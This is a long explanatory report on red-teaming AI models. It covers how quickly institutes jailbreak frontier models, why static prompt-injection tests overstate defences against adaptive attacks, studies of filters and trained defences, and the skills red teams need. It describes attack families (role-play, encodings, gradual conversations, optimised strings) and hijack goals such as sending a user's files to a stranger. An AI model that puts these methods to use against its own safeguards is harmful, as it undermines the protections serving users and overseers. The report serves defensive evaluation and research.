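Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the Institute, called time a "pretty rough metric" when he presented these results. The testers often have help that outsiders lack. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the Institute unreleased prototypes, internal policy guidance and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. A novice would probably take much longer than the Institute's experts, but a determined group could spend far more than seven hours.

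Safeguards have improved unevenly. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies) reports that the same model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, later found that the cost of jailbreaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold. Models with openly released parameters are the hardest to defend, because anyone can cheaply remove their refusal training and the developer cannot repair copies that other people hold.

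The Institute attributes the gains mainly to developers' investment in measures such as extra monitoring models and faster repair of reported jailbreaks. It found little sign that greater capability alone makes models safer. When it compared models' robustness in a public attack competition with their scores on a difficult science test, the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A new model may therefore be no harder to break than an old one if its developer has not worked on its safeguards.

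### Newer models in 2026

When the Institute published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* in February 2026, it had still broken every model it had tested and had partly automated the search for attacks. The times it published later mostly concern cyberattacks, so they cannot be used to extend the comparison between 10 minutes and seven hours.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23 (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). The Decoder reported that the Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

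By June 3, outside testers were already attacking the next model, GPT-5.6. In each round of testing, the Institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed its safeguards in response. The Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, though it could see the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the Institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

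An individual attack can stop working very soon after it is discovered. OpenAI's automated red team found a universal jailbreak that let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, despite the safeguards. After the company added further protections, the same attack completed none. Amazon researchers jailbroke Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. After a temporary shutdown, Anthropic restored the model with a new classifier that it said blocked that exploit in over 99% of cases, CybersecAsia reported. Neither result shows how well the new protections would work against a different attack.

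The next large step came in September with GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, according to the company, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that neither previously known cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations of them produced a successful exploit on the company's benchmark. Four private red teams also found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. But OpenAI's automated searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, which the company then took steps to block. A red team that knew only the techniques it had learned by June would have had little success against Astra in September, and might have concluded that nobody could break it.

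Tests can go out of date as quickly as attacks. By September, OpenAI had retired two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models almost always passed them. The replacements, introduced with GPT-5.6, included a test of whether users could override a developer's instructions. Astra resisted 99.99% of those attacks, so that test was no longer useful for telling strong models apart either.

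### How fast is the attack surface really moving?

There is a good case that the pace of change is exaggerated. The jailbreaks of 2023 changed slowly enough for a detector to keep up by itself, and old methods still work on some recent models. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some of the systems it tested in its latest round. In August 2026, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* described research that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models.

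Familiar methods still sometimes work against well-defended models. Franco (2026) tested two Anthropic models with "tree-of-attacks", an automated search that repeatedly refines its prompts. Researchers were already publishing iterative attacks like this in 2023. The search got Claude Opus 4.8 to comply with 11.5% of harmful goals, and Claude Fable 5 with 6.1% at worst. It usually needed only one or two rounds of refinement and no human expert. These rates are low, but an attacker can choose which goals to pursue and keep trying.

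The main families of jailbreak have also changed little. In November 2026, Business Standard's *Explained* listed role-play, coded or translated requests, conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually, invented examples of a model complying, and strings of text that confuse safety training. Piet and colleagues describe role-play, unusual languages and encodings among the early jailbreaks. GCG, which produces confusing strings, dates from 2023, and Microsoft described Crescendo, which steers a conversation gradually, in 2024.

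These families last because developers train models to follow instructions but also to refuse some of them. A jailbreak exploits this conflict by disguising a request the model should refuse as one it should follow. Prompt injection is just as durable, because models still do not reliably separate commands from data. Many models also share weaknesses. In CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a guest described jailbreaks he found on small open models that then worked on frontier systems.

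But a tester who knows that role-play can work still has to find a role-play prompt that works on this month's model. The Institute's experts knew the general methods well and still needed hours to find an attack on the best-defended systems. A prompt's wording goes out of date whenever a developer trains against it or adds a filter. Targets also change. OpenAI, for example, went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra in less than five months. Connections may change even faster, judging by PromptArmor's count of connector updates.

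Attacks changed slowly in 2023, but they may not always do so. GCG and AutoDAN already existed that year, but they were rare among ordinary users because they took more money and expertise. If cheap automation makes such attacks common, the traffic reaching a detector could change abruptly. Davies expects attacks on well-defended systems to become more complex, because his team has found more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress.

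The company with the email assistant should therefore reword its test messages at least whenever the model or its filters change, and test any new connector before anyone uses it. But the question of whether a stranger's email can make the assistant send out a file without approval will probably stay the same for years.

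## Why can a fixed set of tests mislead?

A static test runs the same set of attacks, collected in advance, against every system. Suppose the company with the email assistant tests a new filter on its 500 stored messages and the filter blocks 495 of them, a score of 99%. The stranger doesn't have to use any of those messages. If one message fails, the stranger can write another, and keep going until something gets through. This is an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the particular defence.

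The 99% fairly measures how the filter handles known attacks. It can be a very poor guide to how the filter will do against a persistent attacker, especially if developers trained the filter on similar messages. The score may not even show that the filter helps, because a newer model might have ignored most of the 500 messages without it.

### The lesson from image classifiers

Image recognition researchers learned this slowly, before chatbots became popular. Since about 2013, they have known that tiny changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make an image classifier (a model that labels pictures) give the wrong label. They call such a picture an adversarial example.

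The usual way to make one is to take many small steps. The attacker calculates which changes to the pixels would increase the classifier's error fastest, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats:

xₙ₊₁ = Proj(xₙ + α · g)

Here xₙ is the current picture, g is the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest), α is the step size, and Proj pulls the picture back if it has moved too far from the original.

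*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on making the gradient useless, for example by adding random changes to each picture or a processing step that has no gradient. Pictures that fooled the classifier still existed, but the standard method could no longer find them. The researchers averaged over the randomness, or replaced the step without a gradient with a smooth approximation, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. Several classifiers that had seemed robust then got every attacked picture wrong.

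One of the two remaining defences still classified 47% of attacked pictures correctly. It used adversarial training, in which developers generate new attacks against the model throughout training and teach it to resist them.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test has failed to measure robustness. One sign is that an attack sometimes fails even when it can change the picture without limit. An attack with that freedom should defeat any classifier, so the attack itself must be flawed.

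Researchers responded by testing their defences adaptively. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then broke all 13 of the recent defences they examined, most of which had passed adaptive tests by their own developers. A common mistake in those tests was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones the developers had tried, and often targeted only one or two parts of a complicated defence.

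Defences have not fared much better since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. Adversarial training has held up, but it works poorly for large models and makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures. Some other defences have mathematical guarantees, but these usually cover only changes even smaller than those a person would miss.

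### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Many of the people who broke the image defences later turned to language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complained in *The Attacker Moves Second* that language-model defences were being tested less well than image defences had been a decade earlier. Developers typically reused old collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections, or ran a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence.

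The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 defences of four kinds. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra text marks or repeats the trusted instructions, or tells the model to resist harmful requests | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more against each |
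| Training | The model learns from examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Filtering | A separate model screens the text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90%, 94%, 90%, 71% |
| Secret knowledge | A hidden check reveals whether planted text has changed the model's behaviour | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80%, 95% |

All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each one came to working, selects the most promising, and uses what it has learned to propose better ones. There were four versions of this loop:

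- The gradient method adapts the technique for images to text. It is unreliable because text can't change by tiny amounts, and the researchers used it against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for better attempts.
- The search method asks a language model to rewrite earlier attempts, while another model grades the results from 1 to 10.
- Human red-teamers write the attacks themselves. More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, where they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded.

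The contrast was greatest for defences that relied on training. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. The search method succeeded 96% of the time on tasks from the same benchmark. The model had learned to resist a particular collection of attacks, but not attacks written specifically for it.

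Nasr and colleagues concluded, as Athalye's group had for images, that training helps only when developers keep generating strong new attacks as they train. OpenAI has since adopted this approach. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain that models quickly overfit to fixed collections of attacks, so the company trained GPT-5.6 against an attacking model that had learned by competing with defenders that kept improving. They still describe robustness as far from solved.

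Hidden checks also failed. MELON, one such check, runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent takes the same action again, the planted text must have caused it. The search method succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on one model without any information about the defence. When the researchers gave it a description of the defence, it found attacks that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

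### When every defence scores zero

The results for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, may be the most revealing because the static test showed no difference between its defences. The table compares AgentDojo's stock attack with the search method and shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence added to GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed | Stock attack succeeded | Search succeeded |
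|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 76% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 75% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 77% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 42% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 61% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 66% | 0% | 71% |

The stock attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini was zero with or without PromptGuard. Someone who tested only that attack could have wrongly credited PromptGuard with the result. PromptGuard made no difference against the search method either.

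These figures also qualify the paper's headline result of above 90%, which applies mostly to weaker base models. Some defences seem to have helped GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting, for example, reduced the search method's success rate from 75% to 47%. But results varied a lot between individual searches, so small differences between rows mean little. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger budget to produce high success rates against GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

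### People against programs

The human contestants and the search method had 29 scenarios in common, each combining a task, a model and a defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all 29.

This comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of several hundred people succeeded, while the search method ran only once on each. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So the result is better evidence that inviting many people helps than that a typical human red-teamer outperforms the search.

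Individual submissions rarely worked. In one challenge, where GPT-5 Mini used Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded. A red team that made 50 attempts at such a challenge would probably have found no successful attack.

### The US government's hijacking tests

The US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found a similar gap in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its tests of an agent running on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The best existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

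The testers developed the attacks on one random group of office tasks and measured success on others that they had set aside, which makes it unlikely that they had merely tuned the attacks to a few easy tasks. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and messaging environments, so an attacker may not need to know exactly what the victim's agent is doing.

CAISI also found that the choice of goals affects the result. It added more serious goals to AgentDojo, such as running a program from an untrusted website or sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and often got the agent to carry them out. For a group of five goals, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between goals. The agent often ran a malicious script, while a more elaborate theft of files seldom worked.

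When the testers repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost certainly include at least one success. The actual rate of 80% suggests that some attacks nearly always failed, even when repeated. An attacker would probably have to change the message to make those attacks work.

### Was the attacker too strong?

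Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much computing it takes to break them. This is their answer to a developer who might object that almost any defence will fail against researchers with large computing budgets. They argue that if a cluster of ordinary processors can break a defence in 24 hours, nobody should call it secure in the way that good encryption is.

That standard is reasonable for a researcher who claims to have solved the problem. A company choosing a filter also needs to know how much effort a successful attack takes, and the paper's figures are discouraging. The search method could make up to 800 attempts per scenario, but when it succeeded, the median was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence.

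The attackers' access is a better reason for caution. In the tests on filters, the search method received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider would not normally see. Attackers without access to the target may do much worse. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that attacks developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5. Even with access to GPT-5, their best method succeeded in only about 5% of attempts, and about 30% of the time when it had four attempts.

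How much this protects the email assistant depends on how the company built it. An attacker can buy a commercial product and practise on it, but may have no way to test messages against a filter the company built for itself. Even a private system is not entirely safe, because the attacker can practise on a similar agent, as Zhang and colleagues did with their false-memory emails.

Filters that experts can get past may still block some unskilled or opportunistic attackers, so Nasr and colleagues call them a useful but limited part of a broader defence. Static tests measure this kind of protection fairly well. They also require few resources to repeat, which makes them suitable for regression testing, where testers rerun known attacks after a change to check that old weaknesses have not returned. But good results on these tests do not show that a system can resist all attackers.

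The success rates against the 12 defences are not all comparable, because the researchers followed each original paper's procedure and so used different tasks, models and attacks. PIGuard's 71%, for instance, comes from tests of prompt injection, while Circuit Breakers' 100% comes from tests of jailbreaks. The researchers say they did not intend to rank the defences.

### The same tests for eight defences

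*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform on which researchers can run any combination of attacks, defences and tasks, which makes comparison easier. The paper tests eight defences against prompt injection on 13 datasets, including question answering, summaries and code. The planted instructions were to add phishing links or advertisements, or to show the user false error messages.

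The adaptive attack rewrites an instruction in ten styles. If none of the versions works, it revises them, making a version subtler if the defence detected it and more forceful if the model ignored it. The table gives average results against Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

| Defence | Score on ordinary tasks | Stock attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 99% |
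| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 7% | 21% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 58% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 45% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 79% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 92% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| AttentionTracker | 15% | 0% | 1% |

Testing with the stock attack gave misleading attack success rates and ranked the defenses in the wrong order. PISanitizer looked best because the stock attack succeeded only 4% of the time and the defense did not reduce usefulness, but the adaptive attack succeeded 86% of the time. DataSentinel and DataFilter looked worse but resisted the adaptive attack better. AttentionTracker blocked almost all attacks, but it also blocked most ordinary work.

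These results also weaken the objection about computing budgets, because the attacker was a small model, Qwen3-4B. However, the target was equally small, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets may not fully reflect real use.

Good results on one static test can also mislead about how a defence will do on another. Attacks never succeeded against the defence PIGuard on four older benchmarks, but a stock attack hidden in long government reports succeeded 72% of the time. Defences also did badly when the planted text contained false information instead of a command, because a filter that looks for suspicious instructions has none to find. In a question-answering test, such text misled the model 81% of the time, with or without PIGuard.

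### Defences that have faced adaptive attacks

Some developers now run adaptive tests on their own defences. The web-agent defence in *WARD* (2026) reportedly withstood PIArena's adaptive attack, which succeeded about 92% of the time against both PromptArmor and PromptGuard. But its developers ran that test themselves, and most of the 13 image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed their own developers' adaptive tests.

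An adaptive attack can also fail because it isn't working properly. *RAISED* (2026) presents a method for training agents to resist prompt injection and tests it with an automated attack that learns from its partial successes. In most configurations, the attack had no partial successes to learn from. The paper states that a failed run is not evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks, rather than reporting a success rate of zero.

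The gap between static and adaptive test results is not always enormous. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static and adaptive attacks against each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On another, the adaptive rate was 11.5 percentage points higher.

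The most promising results in 2026 came from defences that do not depend on the model's judgement. Nasr and colleagues had left out a related group of defences, in which the agent settles its plan before reading any untrusted text. Their attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios, since planted text can't change a plan that is already settled. But such an agent can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads, such as following the instructions in a manager's email.

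A more flexible approach lets the agent plan freely but has ordinary software check each action against fixed rules. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warned that confidence in these systems also rests mainly on static tests. They then tested one such system, Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use and how it may use them. Progent reduced the success rate of stock attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with Progent in mind did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The test was small and used a weak model and a single attack template, so a more determined attacker might still succeed.

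*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence. An adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine differently defended systems. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary code to check each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Checking for a known secret is easier than judging whether an email should be sent, but the company could use a similar check to block any message that contains its customer list.

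### An attacker as strong as the target

By late 2026, even some adaptive tests had become too easy for the best models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that static attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. Attacks that people devised in a public contest now succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models.

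The Google DeepMind researchers built a stronger attacker from 16 cooperating agents that share notes and can make up to 320 attempts per scenario. They also changed the attacker's goal to making the model take some harmless but irrelevant action, such as recording a blood-pressure reading while booking a tutoring session. This removes the clue that a harmful goal gives. A model told to steal a password may refuse because it recognises theft, even if it hasn't noticed that the order came from a stranger.

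The table shows how often Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, resisted attacks in 100 such scenarios.

| Model running the attack | Attempts allowed | Scenarios in which Argon resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash | 150 | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 66% |

Testers using any of the three weaker attackers would have concluded that Argon was immune. Memory helped the attacker too. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini resisted in 35% of scenarios if Argon started each one with no record of earlier successes, but in only 5% if it could build up a list of strategies that had worked.

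Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters and other protections that normally surround Gemini, so users of the finished product may be safer than these figures suggest. They recommend several layers of defence because training the model had not been enough by itself.

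## What must a red-teamer be able to do?

People still had to decide what the team of 16 attacking agents should try to make Gemini do, and what would count as success. Red-teamers also have to work out how a system could cause harm, find an attack that works, and judge whether the output is dangerous. Few people can do all of this well, and red teams don't agree on who qualifies. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods. Some asked for no particular expertise, while others used licensed professionals.

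Many red-teamers are new to the job. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who do or manage this work, more than half of whom had under a year's experience. One said that on a typical day he reads about new threats, plans tests with colleagues, sets up a test environment, runs the attacks, and writes a report that suggests repairs to other departments.

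### Working backwards from harm

Threat modelling is the skill of deciding what to attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harm and working backwards to how an attacker could cause it, because teams that start with a favourite technique are less likely to find something that matters. They ask what the system can do and where people will use it. The same model's mistakes would be much more dangerous when summarising patient records than when helping someone write stories.

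For the email assistant, the harm might be a stranger getting the customer list. The team would trace each way the list could get out, then look for everyone who can add text to the model's input.

Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. The firm's account, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), describes how testers used a threat model to find four prompt-injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail. Nobody tested Comet without a threat model for comparison, so the audit can't show how much the threat model helped.

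Threat modelling also helps a team choose realistic methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of phishing pages that had evaded an AI detector. Criminals had made the pages imitate trusted sites to steal passwords, using simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. In Microsoft's own operations, simple methods often worked as well as attacks that calculate gradients, which usually require full access to the model. A red-teamer can therefore be very useful without knowing advanced mathematics.

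### Security testing and knowledge of models

Testers need conventional security skills to find flaws like the outdated video software in the earlier Microsoft case, and these skills also apply to agents. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), Trail of Bits divides a browser into trust zones, such as the conversation with the user and the web pages the agent visits. Every tool that fetches a page or reads a file moves data between zones. The firm writes on its *threat modeling* blog page that attacks exploiting weak barriers between zones could spread false information or leak data from one website to another. It adds that web security specialists had spent years building defences against the same patterns.

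Red-teamers also need to know how developers train and prompt models and connect them to tools. Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attack Atlas* that attacks usually depend on such knowledge, for example knowing which languages are rare in a model's training data.

Inside knowledge can also limit which attacks a tester thinks to try. One of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines, where the defences are already strongest. Another said a manager had told the team to skip any attack documented online because the engineers would already have fixed it. That assumption is risky because the UK AI Security Institute still finds systems that are vulnerable to basic public jailbreaks.

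### Persuasion over many turns

In a gradual jailbreak, the attacker uses each answer to choose the next question, so that no single message looks alarming. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that prompts that seem benign individually can become effective jailbreaks when spread over several turns.

Human testers can be very good at attacks that unfold over several turns. *M2S* (2025) cites research in which they succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had kept the success rate of automated single-message attacks below 10%. But such testing takes a lot of expert time. *AMT-X* (2026) reports that automated attackers have since narrowed the gap.

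Conversational attacks may succeed by persuading the model or just by getting more tries, and the two effects are hard to separate. The automated attacker in *AutoAdv* (2025) succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. Five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%. Real attempts are not fully independent, but the comparison shows that extra turns might help simply because they give the attacker more tries. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that differences between conversational attacks may reflect better prompts, better choices of what to do next, or just more searching. A red team that wants to know whether conversation helps should give its single-message attacker the same number of tries as its conversational one.

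### Testing a system that varies its answers

Red-teamers need to be able to design experiments, because otherwise they can't interpret their results. Microsoft's red team, for example, tested an image generator for gender bias with prompts that mentioned a secretary and a boss without giving their genders. Because one picture of a male boss would have been weak evidence of bias, the testers ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the images by hand.

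Testers need to know how much a series of failed attacks proves. An attack that works in 6% of independent attempts has about a 1 in 22 chance of failing 50 times in a row. To rule out a success rate of 1% with similar confidence, the team needs about 300 consecutive failures. Testers also need to judge whether a repair has worked. If a malicious email succeeds in five of 100 attempts before a repair and two of 100 afterwards, chance could easily explain the difference.

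The team also has to define what counts as a successful attack. Rawat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a request for malware with nonsensical code. A researcher might count this as a jailbreak, but it poses no real threat. Software that searches replies for refusal phrases makes the opposite mistake when it counts an apology followed by the harmful answer as a refusal.

The wording of the testers' instructions can change the result. Feffer and colleagues adapted instructions from five real exercises, gave them to an AI attacker, and ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five open models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%).

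Changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as changing the model, which shifted them by 1.31. More specific instructions could make a model look safer. Against one well-guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but 5.3% when they asked about making the poison ricin.

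Human testers may respond differently from the AI attacker. The examples and definitions were also parts of larger sets of instructions, so other differences between those sets might explain the effects attributed to them. Still, Feffer and colleagues make a good case for publishing the instructions, or at least describing them, along with any success rate.

### Subject experts and distressed users

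Some answers are dangerous only if they are correct. Microsoft's team found that an AI judge works well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech or explicit sexual content, but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity, or chemical and biological weapons. In several operations, the team relied on specialists to assess material that neither its own staff nor a model could evaluate.

However, experts don't always know how people will use an AI product. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees worked on a therapy app whose developers had consulted psychologists. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but some users found them confusing or irritating when they came from an AI, and the team had to shorten them.

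Other tests depend on emotional judgement. Microsoft's red-teamers played people in distress in long conversations with chatbots, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended to harm themselves. Because such users aren't trying to break anything, the team needs to notice when an answer is cold or likely to make matters worse. Microsoft is developing guidelines for these tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines include scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and possible harms sorted by severity.

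### Languages and cultures

In Microsoft's four-language test, Phi-3.5's refusals carried over from English, but the company cautioned that this might not hold for languages with less training data. It also wrote that testers must reconsider what counts as harm in each political and cultural setting, not just translate the prompts.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. One asked a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use would affect his eyesight. The English answer was a sarcastic prediction of blindness, while the Chinese answer was that he shouldn't worry and could use the phone freely. Another, who was working abroad, couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law in their home country.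 A third found that mixing several languages within one sentence worked well as an attack, even on a model that seemed safe in each language separately.

### Which skills last?

Attacks go out of date, so a red-teamer who has memorised a hundred jailbreaks may be of little use next year. Rawat and colleagues note that even the inventors of a supposedly universal attack conceded that a model update could greatly reduce its success.

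Every red-teaming skill has a part that lasts and a part that needs regular updating. The most durable habit is to ask where untrusted input can influence a system that has the power to take actions or read private information. A tester who asked this decades ago would have checked web forms for SQL injection, and a tester who asks it today would check the email assistant's inbox.

| Skill | What lasts | What goes out of date |
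|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Asking where untrusted input meets authority | The list of tools and permissions |
| Security testing | Recognising familiar flaws, such as weak barriers between websites | Which software versions have them |
| Knowledge of models | Understanding that models don't reliably separate commands from data | Which wordings or encodings fool a given model |
| Persuasion | Using each reply to choose the next message | Scripts that worked on an earlier model |
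| Experiment design | Repeating attacks and defining success in advance | Test sets that every new model passes |
| Subject expertise | Telling a workable answer from nonsense | Assumptions about what models know |
| Languages and cultures | Understanding how a reply will come across | Slang, laws, and which languages the safeguards miss |

### A team for the email assistant

Suppose the company with the email assistant can spare three people. The first is a security tester, who draws up the threat model and checks the mail server, file permissions and access tokens. The second is a language model specialist, who writes the hidden instructions and jailbreak conversations and decides how often to repeat each attack. The third is a sales manager, who joins for a day a week and knows which files would do the most damage if they leaked and what a believable customer enquiry looks like.

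The team has no biologist and probably doesn't need one, because the assistant's main risks are leaks and fraud. But if many customers write in Polish, the team should borrow a Polish speaker to write some of the attacks and read the replies.

If the assistant gains a voice interface, the team will need somebody who understands speech recognition. That person would test whether the assistant mishears certain accents, and whether it obeys a command in a voicemail or from a television in the background. The language-model specialist may also be much better at persuading the assistant in writing than aloud.

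Testing a browser requires a web security specialist, who knows how sites keep users logged in and how browsers keep sites apart. The first tester may know mail servers but have little experience with web security. The threat model also has to grow, because the Comet audit showed that a browser assistant can expose a user's mailbox. The company could hire an outside firm. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* puts the price at $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for an assessment of the whole system.

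### Is AI red teaming too technical?

Nobody on this team studies how employees use the assistant, or whom its mistakes hurt. Critics think this is a common failing. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) argue that companies leave judgements about harm to technical staff, who may have little training in language, history, law or ethics. Social media companies also relied on their own employees at first, and often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4, but most came from cybersecurity or trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms.

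The interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues support the criticism. All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science, 19 studied only single messages, and none had worked with experts from outside computing on red teaming. But most were academics and only three came from industry, so the study is weak evidence about company teams. Microsoft's work with psychologists shows that at least one company consults more widely.

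Ren and colleagues looked at a broader range of workplaces and found that red-teamers seldom drew on research about users. When asked whom they were protecting, they gave vague and inconsistent answers. One expert had to test whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four to five thousand sensitive words. Such a test is easy to score but misses any harm that doesn't involve a listed word.

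Majumdar and colleagues propose teams that also include policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the product's field. These teams would work through seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) want to combine red teaming with field tests, which observe people using a system in ordinary conditions. A field test of the email assistant might reveal that busy employees approve outgoing files without reading the request. A purely technical test could miss this and record the approval step as a working safeguard.

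The remedy would be expensive and difficult to carry out. Forrester's prices are for security assessments, so field studies and a wider range of experts would probably cost extra. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their plan requires organisational changes, new tools and much more coordination between departments. Schwartz and colleagues say that many organisations lack the skills to turn users' feedback into product changes. Even volunteers take considerable effort to organise. Gillespie and colleagues also warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation for a company's benefit can become exploitative.

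A broader team also needs managers who will listen to it. Eleven of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said red teaming started only after developers had built the software, when repairs are expensive and unwelcome. One said his boss had hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Starting earlier would take more staff time but could avoid some of those late repairs. The case for broader teams is persuasive, but it rests mainly on argument and interviews, and nobody has yet shown how many more harms such teams would find.

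### The strain of the work

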